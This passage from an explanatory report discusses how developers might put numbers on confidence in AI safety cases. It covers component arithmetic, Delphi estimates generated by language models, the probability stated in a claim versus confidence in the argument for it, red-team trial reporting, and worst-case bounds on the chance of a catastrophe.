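- Adding up the doubts, 95% confidence overall leaves 5% / 7 = 0.71% of doubt for each component, so each needs 99.3% confidence.
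- Multiplying the confidences, which assumes that the components are independent, each needs the seventh root of 0.95, which is also 99.3%.

A full safety case has many more components, and with 70, each would need 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues expected even 99.3% to be very difficult to reach when the evidence consists of judgements about the future, such as what attackers will try. They noted that the result applies to arguments in which every component must hold, and that several different lines of evidence for the same claim might help. The question would again be whether those lines of evidence could be wrong for the same reason.

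The component probabilities came from an adapted Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. Here, language models played all the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and the reasoning easier to inspect, but the estimates can still be wrong. The simulated experts may also agree because they come from the same model, rather than because the evidence is good.

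Barrett and colleagues distinguish between two easily confused probabilities. One is stated in the claim, such as "the chance of cyber harm above a certain cost is at most 1%", and the other is the confidence that the argument for the claim is sound. They compare the second to confidence in a weather forecaster, who deserves 95% confidence after being right 19 times out of 20, whatever the forecast is. A developer can often gain confidence by making a weaker claim. Bloomfield and Rushby advise including any desired probability for the system's behaviour in the claim, so that the argument has to justify it.

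Numerical estimates help a developer see which doubts matter most and whether further work is worth doing. They also let a decision-maker account for scale, since a model that fails once in a million requests could be acceptable for 1,000 users and unacceptable for a billion. Barrett and colleagues found that even trying to estimate probabilities improved the safety case. Without numbers, "acceptably safe" can mean something different to the company, the regulator and the public, and nobody can later check whether the claim was right.

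The main argument against giving numbers is that most of them would be guesses. Nobody has a record of past AI safety cases that would show whether claims made with 95% confidence come true 95% of the time. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, adds that safety engineers usually limit their claims to stated conditions and intended use. He thinks that applying the same methods to very capable AI runs into unsolved scientific problems. For a general-purpose chatbot, the conditions would have to cover almost everything people might type, and misuse is one of the main risks. A precise figure could hide these difficulties from an executive who reads only the summary.

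Barrett and colleagues mention a third approach, in which a developer justifies a probability by following a standard that defines it. They name DO-178C as an example, although that standard disclaims any link between compliance and a failure probability. They are right that no equivalent standard exists for advanced AI. A future one would probably need the same disclaimer until someone had checked its method against real failure rates.

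Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different claims. A developer that has counted trials, such as 10 attacks in 122 runs or none in 10,000 requests, has little excuse for leaving out the number and its bound. Kaur's proposed reporting template includes the exact counts, the unit of a trial, the grouping of the prompts and the team's success rate against a model known to be unsafe.

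Claims about catastrophes are harder, because even an honest statement of confidence can mislead. Suppose a safety case gives 95% confidence that a model has at most a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. This puts no limit on how high the chance could be in the remaining 5% of the assessor's belief. In the worst case, by Bishop and colleagues' formula, the assessor's overall probability of a catastrophe that year is about 5%, or 50,000 times the claimed figure. If the assessor can also show with near certainty that the chance is no higher than one in 1,000, the worst case falls to about one in 20,000.
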